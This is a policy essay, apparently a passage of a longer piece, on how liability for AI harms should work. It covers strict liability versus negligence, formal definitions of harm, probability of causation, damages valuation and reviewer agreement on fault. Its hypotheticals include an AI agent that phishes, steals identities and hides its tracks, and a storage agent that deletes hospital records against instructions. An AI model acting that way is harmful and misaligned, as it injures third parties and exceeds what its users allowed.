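Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, a 2025 essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball, attacks American tort law more broadly. Ball's main example is Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper in California. In 2014 a broken hose soaked Johnson in the weedkiller Roundup, and doctors diagnosed non-Hodgkin lymphoma a few months later. A San Francisco jury awarded $289 million against the manufacturer, Monsanto, and appeals cut this to about $21 million. Ball argues that almost no evidence shows that this amount of exposure causes cancer, and asks why juries so often find dangers in products that expert regulators consider safe.

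The experts were less united than Ball suggested. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, as probably carcinogenic to humans, while other bodies, including the US Environmental Protection Agency, disagreed. The case is therefore weak evidence that the jury was wrong about the cause. It is better evidence that the size of an award can be arbitrary, since judges cut the award by about 93% for the same man and the same illness.

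Ball also pointed out that juries have a great deal to decide when they apply the word "caused". A parent may notice a child's illness in the weeks after a vaccination, or a driver may crash on a badly designed road. Specialists argue about the cause in such cases, yet in American law jurors with no relevant training often decide it.

Ball, borrowing a comparison from the writer Peter Huber, called the result a casino, in which most injured people get nothing and a few win large sums. Such a system could still deter harm properly if its payouts were right on average, however unfair it was to the victims. But Ball also claimed that most claimants lose and that lawyers pursue the richest plausible defendant instead of the most culpable one. These would be systematic errors, the first making companies too careless and the second making rich companies too cautious. Ball gave no figures to show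 which effect is larger.

Ball's criticism of courts is not support for evaluators of conduct. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball complains of the "arbitrary whims of disconnected regulators or courts" and suggests that AI systems could negotiate contracts dividing the risk between developers and their business customers. In return, developers would be protected from tort claims. Ball says these contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but the hospital's patient would have no part in the negotiation. Ball also considers protecting companies that follow industry best practice, which would require someone to judge whether they had followed it.

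### How judgments of conduct return under harm-based rules

In practice, courts still consider at several stages of a strict liability case whether the defendant behaved well, even though strict liability is supposed to make this unnecessary.

The judge first has to decide whether strict liability applies. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, treats an activity as abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care. Weil considers training frontier models clearly uncommon because it needs so much computing power, so the main issue is how much risk remains despite reasonable care. To settle that, the judge has to form a view of what reasonable care in AI development looks like and how much danger it would leave.

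Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, doubts that a judge could do this without relying on the reasoning used in negligence cases. Ramakrishnan sees no deep conceptual line between a model that can carry out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws in simple code. They differ in how much harm a developer should expect from releasing the model, and so in how good a reason the developer needs to release it. Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon.

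However, a judge can settle whether a whole class of activity is dangerous. Someone who injures a neighbour while blasting with dynamite does not get a fresh hearing on whether blasting is dangerous. If courts classified an AI activity the same way, a developer could not escape liability in later cases by appearing careful. An individual defendant therefore has less to manipulate at this stage than in a safety review.

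Product liability raises questions of conduct in many more cases. In a correction to the first essay, Hyperdimensional noted that the 1998 Restatement moved design defects to a "risk-utility" test, which resembles negligence. Under the California jury instructions that Ramakrishnan quotes, the claimant must first prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The manufacturer then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what disadvantages it would have had. In the hospital case, the jury might have to decide whether the agent should have asked for confirmation before every deletion, even if this made it much slower.

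The test also suits AI models poorly, because developers find a model's internal settings through training instead of designing each one. Ramakrishnan argues that if the complaint is that the developer tested too little before release, asking jurors about an "alternative design" is at best an indirect way of asking about the testing. Under an ordinary negligence instruction, jurors would consider the testing directly.

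Causation involves judgment too. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. The theft would not have happened without the model, but virtually all courts would refuse to hold its developer liable for that reason alone. The doctrine of proximate cause excludes harms that are too remote or too different from the danger that justified liability. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), for example, blasting frightened the mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. Although the blasting caused the loss, the Supreme Court of Washington refused to apply strict liability, because the risk of frightening mink is not what makes blasting exceptionally dangerous. A court would likewise have to decide whether kidney failure is the sort of harm that makes releasing a storage agent dangerous.

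Judges may also accept weaker proof of causation when the defendant behaved badly. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), which Ramakrishnan cites, a ship's captain decided against a rescue after a seaman disappeared overboard. Over five hours had passed between the last sighting of the man and the discovery that he was gone. There was no proof that a search would have saved him, but the appeals court still required full damages. Ramakrishnan expects judges to do something similar in AI cases where the evidence on causation is unclear. Under strict liability, they might do so without admitting it or, more speculatively, they might reject more claims because they could no longer rely on the defendant's negligence to make up for weak proof of causation. If this is right, some findings about causation are partly judgments of the defendant's conduct.

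Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, moves the inquiry from the developer's conduct to the AI's. Weil gives the example of an AI agent that is told to start a profitable internet business and does so by sending phishing emails, stealing people's identities and covering its tracks. The victims could recover from the developer without showing that it was careless. They would have to prove that the agent's behaviour would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some torts depend on a person's state of mind, so the bill lets a court presume that the AI had the state of mind the court would infer from similar human behaviour. The court would therefore still have to assess conduct, judging the agent's actions much as a grader of AI outputs would.

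Conduct matters most in punitive damages. Weil told AXRP that current American law allows them only for malice or recklessness. Weil would instead base them on the risk the developers should have seen. Each side would call experts to argue about that risk, and the jury would have to infer something from how the system failed without inferring too much. Weil acknowledged that, in one sense, the risk of a worse disaster is zero once everyone knows it did not happen, so the jury can learn only part of what it needs to know from the injury.

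Even compensation for pain may depend on how angry the jury is. Ramakrishnan says awards for pain and suffering, like punitive damages, tend in practice to grow with the perceived wrongdoing. This gives claimants a reason to bring up bad conduct under any liability rule. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week before releasing the chatbot he used. OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly.

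### Ramakrishnan's limits on tort

Some of Ramakrishnan's objections would remain even if courts never made mistakes. One is that liability discourages companies from investigating the harm they cause. A developer that studies its model's dangers creates documents that a claimant can use to prove causation and show that the developer knew of the danger.

The effect can influence how developers release models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it, and after a cyberattack those logs might show that the attacker relied on it. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy privately, and victims will struggle to prove which model the attacker used. Publishing may therefore be more dangerous yet lead to fewer successful claims. Under negligence, but not under strict liability, a jury could hold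 the choice to publish against the developer, which gives it some reason to be careful.

Another objection is that some harms are larger than a developer could pay for. Ramakrishnan compares two ways of releasing a model, one with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and the other with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. The second is more profitable, and the developer owns less than $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion in the first case and $50 billion in the second, but either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care, and the company might survive. In this case, judging conduct provides an incentive that even a perfect measurement of harm could not. Weil's punitive damages for near misses are meant to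 solve this problem, but a court awarding them would again have to decide what the developer should have known.

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability makes developers pay for the harm they do to others without rewarding them for the good. A medical chatbot that suggests diagnoses might save many lives but occasionally contribute to a death by suggesting a plausible but wrong one. If the developer has to pay for every such death but cannot charge for most of the benefit, the developer may withdraw a service that does more good than harm. Weil would address this by subsidising beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about whether to offer diagnoses, and that a government would need considerable expertise to subsidise particular capabilities in particular circumstances.

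In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 Ramakrishnan thought that these capabilities were appearing and that government officials or independent experts urgently needed the power to check developers' safety work before anyone was hurt. Ramakrishnan would still keep tort law, mainly negligence law, as a backstop because regulators may be incompetent or too close to the industry.

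### Whether a fallible verdict can still track the facts

Philosophers who study legal evidence have answered the general form of this scepticism. In *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006), Larry Laudan distinguished whether a defendant committed a crime from whether the prosecution proved it. A jury can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. It makes sense to call that conviction a mistake only if there is a fact, independent of the verdict, about who committed the crime. In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), Alvin Goldman proposed judging institutions, including courts, by how well they lead people to true beliefs compared with the available alternatives.

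A finding can be useful even when it is often wrong. Suppose a developer's system caused the injury in 100 of 200 claims, and courts find causation in 80 of those 100 and in 30 of the other 100. Of the 110 findings against the developer, 80 are correct, or about 73%. Before the trials, an observer would have given each claim a 50% chance of being true, so the verdicts are informative. This holds even if, as Frank argues, courts only ever have beliefs about the facts. But the example assumes that the developer cannot alter the error rates, an assumption disputed in point 18. It also assumes that someone knows those rates, and a court rarely gets an independent test of whether it was right about causation.

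Scientific evidence also needs human interpretation. People build the instruments, decide which readings to discard and argue about what the rest mean. If relying on human judgment stopped feedback from being reality-like, even rainfall measurements would not qualify. Verdicts therefore cannot be dismissed just because people produce them, but this argument does less to defend an individual verdict. Rival scientists can repeat an experiment, and a false theory keeps producing failed predictions, but nobody can repeat the night at the hospital. A large number of lawsuits does not fully solve this problem. Ball counted about 154,000 further claims over Roundup, but if many juries hear the same disputed studies, their verdicts are not independent measurements of whether it causes cancer.

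Adversarial trials offer a more specific defence against deception. A claimant has a financial reason to look for missing logs and misleading testimony, and the European directive lets a court presume a defect when a company disobeys an order to disclose evidence. An AI system's rater often has no opponent to point out deception and no power to penalise silence. Point 18 is therefore less damaging to courts than to ordinary AI training, if the claimant can find capable experts. Ramakrishnan warns that this may be difficult, because many independent AI specialists used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, or rely on them for access to their models.

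Critics answer point 21 by saying that trainers can penalise bad behaviour as readily as false predictions, and this answer can be extended to courts. A legislature can choose to penalise harm, and a company ordered to pay loses the money whether or not it agrees with the verdict. Even a fallible court can therefore put real pressure on a developer. But that pressure pushes the developer to reduce the number and size of verdicts against it, which reduces harm only to the extent that verdicts track harm. A failed safety review can also cost a company money, so the critics' answer gives no reason to prefer a court's finding of harm to an evaluator's judgment of conduct.

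## The view that harm depends on a baseline and a price

There may be no single right answer about harm until somebody has chosen a baseline and a price. Calling an act harmful means comparing a person's life with the life she would otherwise have had, which is the baseline. Saying how harmful it was also requires a price for the difference between the two. This objection goes deeper than most scepticism about verdicts, which assumes that there is a right answer and that a court may miss it.

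### Harm as a comparison

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the "counterfactual comparative account" as the most widely accepted definition of harm. Under this account, an act harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. Courts reason in a similar way. *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages* (Allen, Brain and Lacerda, 2025), a chapter of a manual for American judges, defines damages as the difference between the claimant's economic position without the harmful act and their actual position.

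In the hospital case, somebody has to choose what would have happened otherwise. The agent might have deleted only junk files, or it might have asked an administrator, who might have approved the deletion anyway. Or the hospital might never have bought an agent, and its overfull disks might have crashed that same night.

The law narrows the choice of baseline, partly by judging conduct. Allen and colleagues explain that the imagined world used as the baseline should replace the defendant's unlawful actions with "proper actions", so somebody has to decide what the proper actions would have been. This is harder under strict liability, because the defendant may have done nothing improper.

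The baseline also depends on the kind of claim. Suppose the hospital paid $50,000 for an agent that should have saved it $200,000 in storage costs, and the agent saved nothing. Leaving the lost records aside, a court would award $200,000 to put the hospital where it would have been if the supplier had kept its promise, or $50,000 to put it where it would have been if it had never dealt with the supplier. Allen and colleagues associate the larger measure with breach of contract and the smaller one mainly with torts.

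Experts can also choose the wrong baseline. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), cable subscribers accused Comcast of raising prices in four ways, but the trial court let them pursue only one of these theories as a group. The subscribers' expert had compared actual prices with those in a market free of all four. The Supreme Court rejected the calculation because it did not isolate the harm from the one remaining theory.

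### Pre-emption and failing to benefit

Pre-emption, the philosophers' term for cases where something else was about to cause the same loss, is a problem for the comparative account. Richens and colleagues give the example of Alice, who steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so on a simple reading of the account Alice did not harm him. Eve did not harm him either, because she never took anything.

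Similarly, suppose criminals had already broken into the hospital's network and were about to lock the database when the agent deleted it. The doctor would have lacked the record either way, so the simple account implies that the deletion did not harm the woman.

Under this account, it is also hard to distinguish harming someone from failing to help them. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been with the gift, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare this with a customer who decides not to tip a waiter. Americans may well think the customer harmed the waiter, because American waiters depend on tips, while people in countries where nobody expects a tip probably would not. The two cases have the same causal structure and differ only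 in what people expect.

Problems like these led the philosopher Ben Bradley to call harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and to propose replacing it with clearer concepts.

### Two formal definitions

AI researchers who want a system to avoid harm need a definition that a computer can apply. Richens and colleagues start with a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how actions lead to outcomes, and a number for how well off the person is in each outcome, called a utility. The user then picks a default action. The harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, or zero if she would not have been better off:

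harm = average of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

The average covers everything that might have happened under the default, given what the observer knows about the case.

In one example, Richens and colleagues consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Under either treatment, 200 of every 1,000 patients die. The table compares those deaths with two baselines. It assumes, as they do, that the traits that determine how a patient responds are independent.

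| Treatment given to 1,000 patients | Deaths | Of these, would have lived untreated | Of these, would have lived with the other treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 200 | 0 | 160 |
| Treatment 2 | 200 | 100 | 160 |

Counting deaths would not distinguish the two treatments. Only treatment 2 does harm compared with no treatment, but the two do equal harm compared with each other. Richens and colleagues think no treatment is the usual baseline for a medicine, but they leave the choice to whoever asks the question.

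Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. In their definition, an act harms a person if she ends up below that level and the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. They test for causation by imagining a different act while holding some other facts as they actually were. If Alice had not stolen the clubs, and Eve still had not stolen them either, Bob would have kept them. The definition therefore implies that Alice harmed Bob, which solves the pre-emption problem. Richens and colleagues reach the same answer by considering only the direct effect of Alice's theft and ignoring its effect on Eve.

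The definitions disagree about another of Richens and colleagues' examples. A soldier is drowning, and an officer who has a duty to help decides not to. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will shoot him if the officer does not. The second sniper kills the soldier.

Richens and colleagues compare this with a rescue attempt. The first sniper would have killed the soldier, so the officer did not harm him. The definition of Beckers and colleagues lets one hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer's decision counts as harming the soldier. Richens and colleagues consider this a false positive because the imagined rescue could never have happened. Everyone agrees about the river, the snipers and the death, so more evidence could not settle the disagreement.

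Each group also objects to the choices that the other's account leaves to the modeller. Beckers and colleagues argue that choosing which causal paths to count lets a modeller tailor the result. They also give the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug that triggers a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did no harm under Richens and colleagues' account. Richens and colleagues reply that the natural default in that case is to give no drug, and that Beckers and colleagues can also get odd results if they choose the wrong default level of well-being.

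The choice of options can matter as much as the choice of default. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds. It steers into a safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob, less than the collision would have. The manufacturer assumes that drivers need ten seconds to take over, so it gives the car only two options, the fence or the collision. Bob says that he could have avoided both if the car had warned him. If the fence and the collision were the only options, the car harmed Bob but prevented something worse. If a warning counts as a third option and Bob is right about his driving, preventing the collision no longer excuses the harm. A court that accepted the manufacturer's list of options would let the party it is judging help choose the baseline.

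### Later attempts to define harm

Beckers and colleagues extended their definition to amounts of harm in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). The main later criticism is aimed at comparisons between pairs of options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three ways of managing tuberculosis that has not yet made the patient ill:

- Without treatment, one-sixth of patients die within a year and the rest still have the dormant infection.
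- With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop an extensively drug-resistant form.
- With weak antibiotics, one-sixth are cured without side effects and the rest develop a less resistant form.

Perfect trials of these options would show that at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched treatment whenever the switch would help at least as many patients as it harmed could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, and end up with an option worse than no treatment.

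Sawant and Stensrud prefer to give each outcome a utility and compare the treatments' average utilities, which cannot produce a circular ranking. But the ranking then depends on the utilities chosen. They give two scales that put the outcomes in the same order, from death to a full cure. On one scale, strong antibiotics rank first and no treatment ranks last, and on the other the treatment ranking is reversed.

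The circle matters more to someone choosing among many policies than to a court, which usually compares one event with one alternative. The dependence on utilities does affect courts, because they must judge how bad each outcome was to set an award. Averages are also of limited use when a court must decide whether to compensate a particular patient.

AI researchers still leave the basic choices in defining harm to people. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm relative to a chosen pair of actions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the system's designers specify which events count as harmful, and the paper calls whether they chose correctly a "very difficult normative question".

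### What perfect statistics leave open

Even with an agreed baseline, a court may be unable to tell whether an exposure harmed a particular person. Suppose that 15 in every 10,000 people exposed to a chemical fall ill, compared with 10 in every 10,000 unexposed people. The figures are exact, and the two groups are otherwise alike. If one of the 15 sues, the court must decide whether the chemical caused that person's illness.

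Without the chemical, 10 people in the exposed group would have fallen ill. So at most 10 of the 15 who did fall ill would have done so anyway, and the chemical must have caused at least 5 of the illnesses. The chance that it caused any given illness is therefore at least 5/15, or one-third.

It could be much higher, because the 10 who would have fallen ill without the chemical need not be among the 15. The chemical might have protected all 10 and made 15 other people ill, in which case it caused every illness. Greenland and Robins (1988) point out that, in general, an exposure causes all the excess cases but can also cause others. Their 1989 paper analysed the probability of causation when each person's illness is partly a matter of chance.

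Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved that statistics of this kind cannot narrow the range without further assumptions. Let p be the rate of illness among exposed people and q the rate among unexposed people. When p is greater than q, the chance that exposure caused an exposed person's illness is at least

(p − q) / p = 1 − q/p

With p = 15/10,000 and q = 10/10,000, the probability of causation could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. The claimant has to show that causation is more likely than not, and this range includes values both below and above 50%.

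If we assume the chemical never protects anybody, the 10 people who would have fallen ill anyway are all among the 15, so the chance is exactly one-third and the claimant loses. But if the chemical protects k people in every 10,000, it must cause 5 + k illnesses, and the chance becomes (5 + k)/15. If it protects 3 people in 10,000, the chance is 8/15, or 53%, and the claimant should win. Nobody could identify those 3 people from the statistics, because they are healthy.

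American courts have often asked whether exposure at least doubles the risk, which puts the lower limit above one-half. Tian and Pearl consider this a cautious reading of "more probable than not", because a claimant with a smaller relative risk might still have a true claim. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smoking and lung cancer, concludes that when the risk less than doubles, population data alone cannot establish whether causation is more likely than not.

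Better data can sometimes settle the matter. In an invented example from Tian and Pearl, 16 in 1,000 patients in a drug company's trial die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it. Based on the trial alone, the chance that the drug killed a patient who died after taking it is at least 12.5%. Outside the trial, 1,000 patients choose the drug and 2 die, while 1,000 decline it and 28 die. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken it. The patients who declined the drug account for all 28 of those deaths, so both patients who died after choosing it would have lived without it, which means the drug killed them.

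Tian and Pearl chose those numbers to make the method look powerful. Shu and Li have since proved a single formula for the tightest possible limits whenever causes and outcomes fall into distinct categories (*Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, 2026). A court can now know exactly how much such data show, though they may still show too little.

This uncertainty differs from the choice of a baseline, because there may be a fact about what made the claimant ill, even if it cannot be established from statistics. The company can still pay the right total, as with market shares in the DES cases. If it pays each of the 15 people one-third of their loss, it pays for the equivalent of 5 illnesses. That total is right if the illnesses the chemical prevented offset those it caused, because the net increase is 5 however many people the chemical protected.

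### The price of an oil spill

Putting a price on harm involves further choices. Suppose kidney failure costs the woman $50,000 a year in earnings for 20 years. If a court awards her damages now, it has to discount those future earnings, because she can invest the money. The loss is worth about $900,000 at a discount rate of 1% and about $620,000 at 5%. Allen and colleagues list the discount rate, the date of valuation and the claimant's likely future among the usual subjects of dispute.

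It is harder to put a dollar value on pain than on lost wages. In the AXRP interview, Weil called most calculations of damages "pretty black box". He also noted that American courts tend to value a death at less than the roughly $10 million that regulators use, largely because tort law leaves out what the victim's life was worth to the victim.

Some losses have no market price. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. Hausman, Leonard and McFadden (1995) put the value of the lost recreation in the Sound at about $4 million. But many Americans who would never visit Alaska also cared about the damage. Economists call the value such people place on the Sound passive-use value, and try to measure it by contingent valuation, which means asking people what they would pay to protect something.

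*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes the survey that followed the spill. Interviewers asked a national sample of households whether they would pay a one-off tax for escort ships to prevent a similar spill. The median household was willing to pay about $31. Across roughly 91 million households, this comes to $2.8 billion, about 700 times the estimate for recreation. Using the average instead of the median gives a larger total, because some households would have paid much more.

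In 1991 Exxon agreed to pay the state and federal governments just over $1 billion in compensation and criminal penalties, about a third of the survey figure. It also spent more than $2 billion on the clean-up. The two sums together are close to the survey figure, but money spent on removing oil does not compensate anyone for the damage that remained. Accounts differ on whether the survey influenced the settlement. According to one, Alaska showed Exxon the results beforehand, while another says the parties settled before the valuation studies were complete.

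Fishermen and other private claimants sued separately. A jury awarded them $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, and an appeals court halved the award. *Environmental & Recreational (Non-Market) Values* records that the Supreme Court cut the remaining $2.5 billion to about $500 million in 2008. The Court tied the punitive damages to the claimants' compensatory damages, so the size of the punishment also depended on the price courts had put on the harm.

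Critics doubted that survey answers measured anything stable. In an experiment that Exxon funded, Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that year that careful surveys could still be reliable enough to be a starting point in court. Leaving out passive use would also mean choosing a price, since it would value most people's concern for Alaska at zero.

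### Counting the dead after Hurricane Maria

Deaths from a disaster can be hard to count, even though a death seems easier to establish than the value of a coastline. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, the official death toll stood at 64 for months. In August 2018 the government raised it to 2,975.

The earlier figure depended on death certificates that linked a death to the storm. Many doctors had no training in recording such deaths, and the storm's effects lasted long after the wind stopped. If a power cut disables a patient's breathing machine in October, the certificate may mention only lung disease.

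The later figure came from Santos-Burgoa and colleagues (2018) at George Washington University. They estimated how many people would have died from September 2017 to February 2018 if the hurricane had not happened, and subtracted this from the number who did die, without trying to identify the victims. The estimate depended on the baseline. About 8% of the population left the island during those months, and a smaller population should have fewer deaths. Accounting for the departures gave 2,975 excess deaths, with a likely range of 2,658 to 3,290, compared with 1,191 when they were ignored.

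Kishore and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 3,300 households and estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017. Their estimate had a range of 793 to 8,498, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

There is strong evidence that the storm killed far more than 64 people, and a baseline that allows for people who left is more accurate than one that ignores them. But nobody can tell from a total of 2,975 which people the storm killed, so a family claiming compensation would still have to show that its own relative was among them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency helps with funeral costs when a family can document that a disaster caused the death. By the end of July 2018, it had approved 75 of 2,431 requests, according to figures it gave members of Congress.

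### The reply

Defenders of harm-based sanctions can accept all of this and still point out that many harms require little construction by a court. If a delivery robot crushes a laptop, the owner would otherwise still have it, and shops sell replacements at a known price. If the robot crushes a pedestrian, a court can establish the death without a survey and its cause without a formal theory. Cases like the drowning soldier matter to philosophers because they separate ideas that usually go together.

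A price set by convention can also be hard to manipulate. Choosing the kilogram as a unit does not let a grocer decide what a bag of flour weighs. Similarly, a legislature could set the payment for a death or the discount rate for lost earnings before an accident, so that a defendant could not argue for a lower figure afterwards. The objection is more serious when the parties argue over the baseline or price after the harm, because each then has money at stake in the answer.

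Judging conduct also requires counterfactuals. Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether the hospital's supplier was careless not to keep a separate backup, which would have cost $10,000 a year. If the chance of losing the records was 1 in 1,000 each year and the loss would have caused $4 million of harm, the backup would have prevented an average of $4,000 of harm a year and was not worth buying. If the loss would have caused $40 million of harm, the average would have been $40,000 a year and the backup was worth buying. The evaluator needs the same baseline and price as the court, and also has to estimate the probability of a loss that may never have happened.

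An evaluator who asks what the AI system thought it was doing still faces the same problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses the comparative account to define how much harm an AI system expects its decisions to cause, and shows that an evaluator can infer only bounds on that expectation from the system's behaviour.

However, some judgments of conduct don't require a counterfactual. To decide whether the PocketOS agent broke an instruction not to run destructive commands, an evaluator only has to compare the instruction with the command. The reply therefore applies to evaluators who weigh risks, but not to those who check compliance with a clear rule.

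### Which harms need the most judgment

Some kinds of harm require more judgment than others before a court can set a payment for them. The table lists them from the least judgment to the most.

| Kind of harm | Baseline | Cause | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable property | The owner would still have it | Usually plain | Market price |
| Death or injury of a known person in a plain accident | The person would have been alive or well | Usually plain | Bills for treatment, but a chosen figure for pain or a life |
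| Lost earnings or profits | A forecast of a career or business | Plain if the injury's cause is plain | Depends on the discount rate |
| Illness with several possible causes | Health without the exposure | Often undecidable for one person | As for other injuries |
| Excess deaths in a population | A statistical model of expected deaths | Clearer for the group than for any member | As for other deaths |
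| Damage to nature that people value without using | The ecosystem without the damage | Often plain | Surveys, or a decision to leave the value out |
| A disaster that nearly happened | An imagined disaster | Nothing has happened yet | An estimated probability multiplied by an estimated loss |

The order is approximate. A lost wedding photograph is property but has no useful market price, and a rare disease with only one known cause may be easier to trace than a car crash. The destroyed disks belong in the first row. The woman's kidney failure belongs in the fourth because her infection could have caused it.

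Claims about AI fall across the whole table. A harm-based sanction for a wiped disk can be calculated from an invoice. The punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses fall in the last row.

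## Whether assessors agree more about harm than about fault

If harm is closer to fact than fault is, people who examine the same case separately should agree more often about the harm. Hospitals are a good place to test this, because researchers have often asked doctors to read the same patients' records and judge whether medical care, rather than the illness, injured the patient, and whether the care was at fault. Researchers have defined fault as negligence, poor quality or a failure to prevent an avoidable injury. These definitions overlap, but a hospital can cause an avoidable injury without being negligent.

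### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two doctors who rarely find anything wrong will agree on most records even if they decide at random. Researchers therefore use kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when assessors always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two assessors agree on 92% of records. If each finds an injury in half the records, random answers at that rate would match 50% of the time, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.84. If each finds an injury in only a tenth of the records, random answers would match 82% of the time, mostly because both assessors would find no injury. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.56.

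By a common convention, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. These labels need care because the reviewers in the example disagree on 8% of records in both cases, but their agreement counts as almost perfect in one and moderate in the other.

### Doctors reading the same records

*The Reliability of Medical Record Review for Estimating Adverse Event Rates* (Thomas and colleagues, 2002) compared three reviews of the same 500 hospital records from Utah and Colorado. Doctors seemed to agree about twice as well on harm as on fault. Between pairs of reviews, kappa was 0.40 to 0.41 for whether care had injured the patient, and 0.19 to 0.23 for whether there had been a negligent injury.

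Part of this gap is mechanical. To record a negligent injury, a reviewer has to find an injury and then negligence, so two reviewers can disagree at either step. Negligent injuries are also rarer than injuries overall, which tends to lower kappa.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Two reviewers each find 100 injuries in 1,000 records, and 46 of these are the same, which gives a kappa of 0.40. Each reviewer attributes 30% of the injuries to negligence. On the 46 injuries they both found, they agree about negligence as well as they agreed about injury, with a kappa of 0.40. They therefore share only about 8 of the 30 negligent injuries that each found, and kappa for negligent injury across all 1,000 records is 0.24. That is close to the figure from Utah and Colorado, although these reviewers are no worse at judging fault than at judging harm.

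The comparison is fairer when reviewers judge fault only in cases where something has already gone wrong. Hofer and colleagues (2000) gave 13 doctors the records of 95 hospital patients who each had a serious problem, such as kidney failure, that showed up in laboratory tests. The doctors rated how far medical care had caused the problem and, separately, how good the care had been. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, asked a committee of specialists in Maastricht to re-examine 50 records of patients who had died, without seeing its earlier findings. The table shows these results alongside those of other studies in which reviewers answered both questions.

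| Records reviewed | Agreement on injury from care | Agreement on fault | How the researchers defined fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 in Utah and Colorado | 0.40 to 0.41 | 0.19 to 0.23 | Negligent injury |
| 95 with a serious laboratory abnormality | 0.36 | 0.14 | Quality of care |
| 50 of patients who died in Maastricht | 0.64 | 0.32 | Preventability |
| Many studies up to 2015, pooled, using one common method | 0.55 | 0.48 | Preventability |
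| Dutch hospitals | 0.25 | 0.40 | Preventability |

The 95 records are the best evidence that harm is easier to agree on. Every patient had the abnormality, and neither rating depended on the other, so the two-step problem does not arise. The Maastricht committee judged preventability for only 23 injuries, which also avoids the problem but makes its result of 0.32 very uncertain, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.65.

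The pooled studies show a much smaller gap. Kappa for preventability ranges from 0.19 to 0.76 across these studies. But in the last row, from *The incidence, root-causes, and outcomes of adverse events in surgical units*, the Dutch reviewers agreed more about preventability than about injury.

An older comparison of 26 papers on hospital case notes found the usual pattern, with reviewers agreeing more when they looked for bad outcomes than when they looked for errors in the process of care. They also agreed more when they applied explicit criteria instead of their own sense of good practice, so agreement about harm may be higher partly because the questions about fault are vaguer.

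Klein and colleagues suspect that their committee did badly on preventability because nobody had defined it, but definitions do not seem to remove the disagreement. In *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients*, clinicians applied three published methods to 1,356 injuries from medicines, and kappa between clinicians was 0.53 to 0.55 with each method. The three methods gave nearly identical answers, with kappas of 0.88 or more, so changing the clinician changed the answer much more than changing the definition did. Clinicians agreed less about whether an injury was definitely or only probably preventable, with kappas of 0.30 to 0.40.

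### Disagreement about what caused the harm

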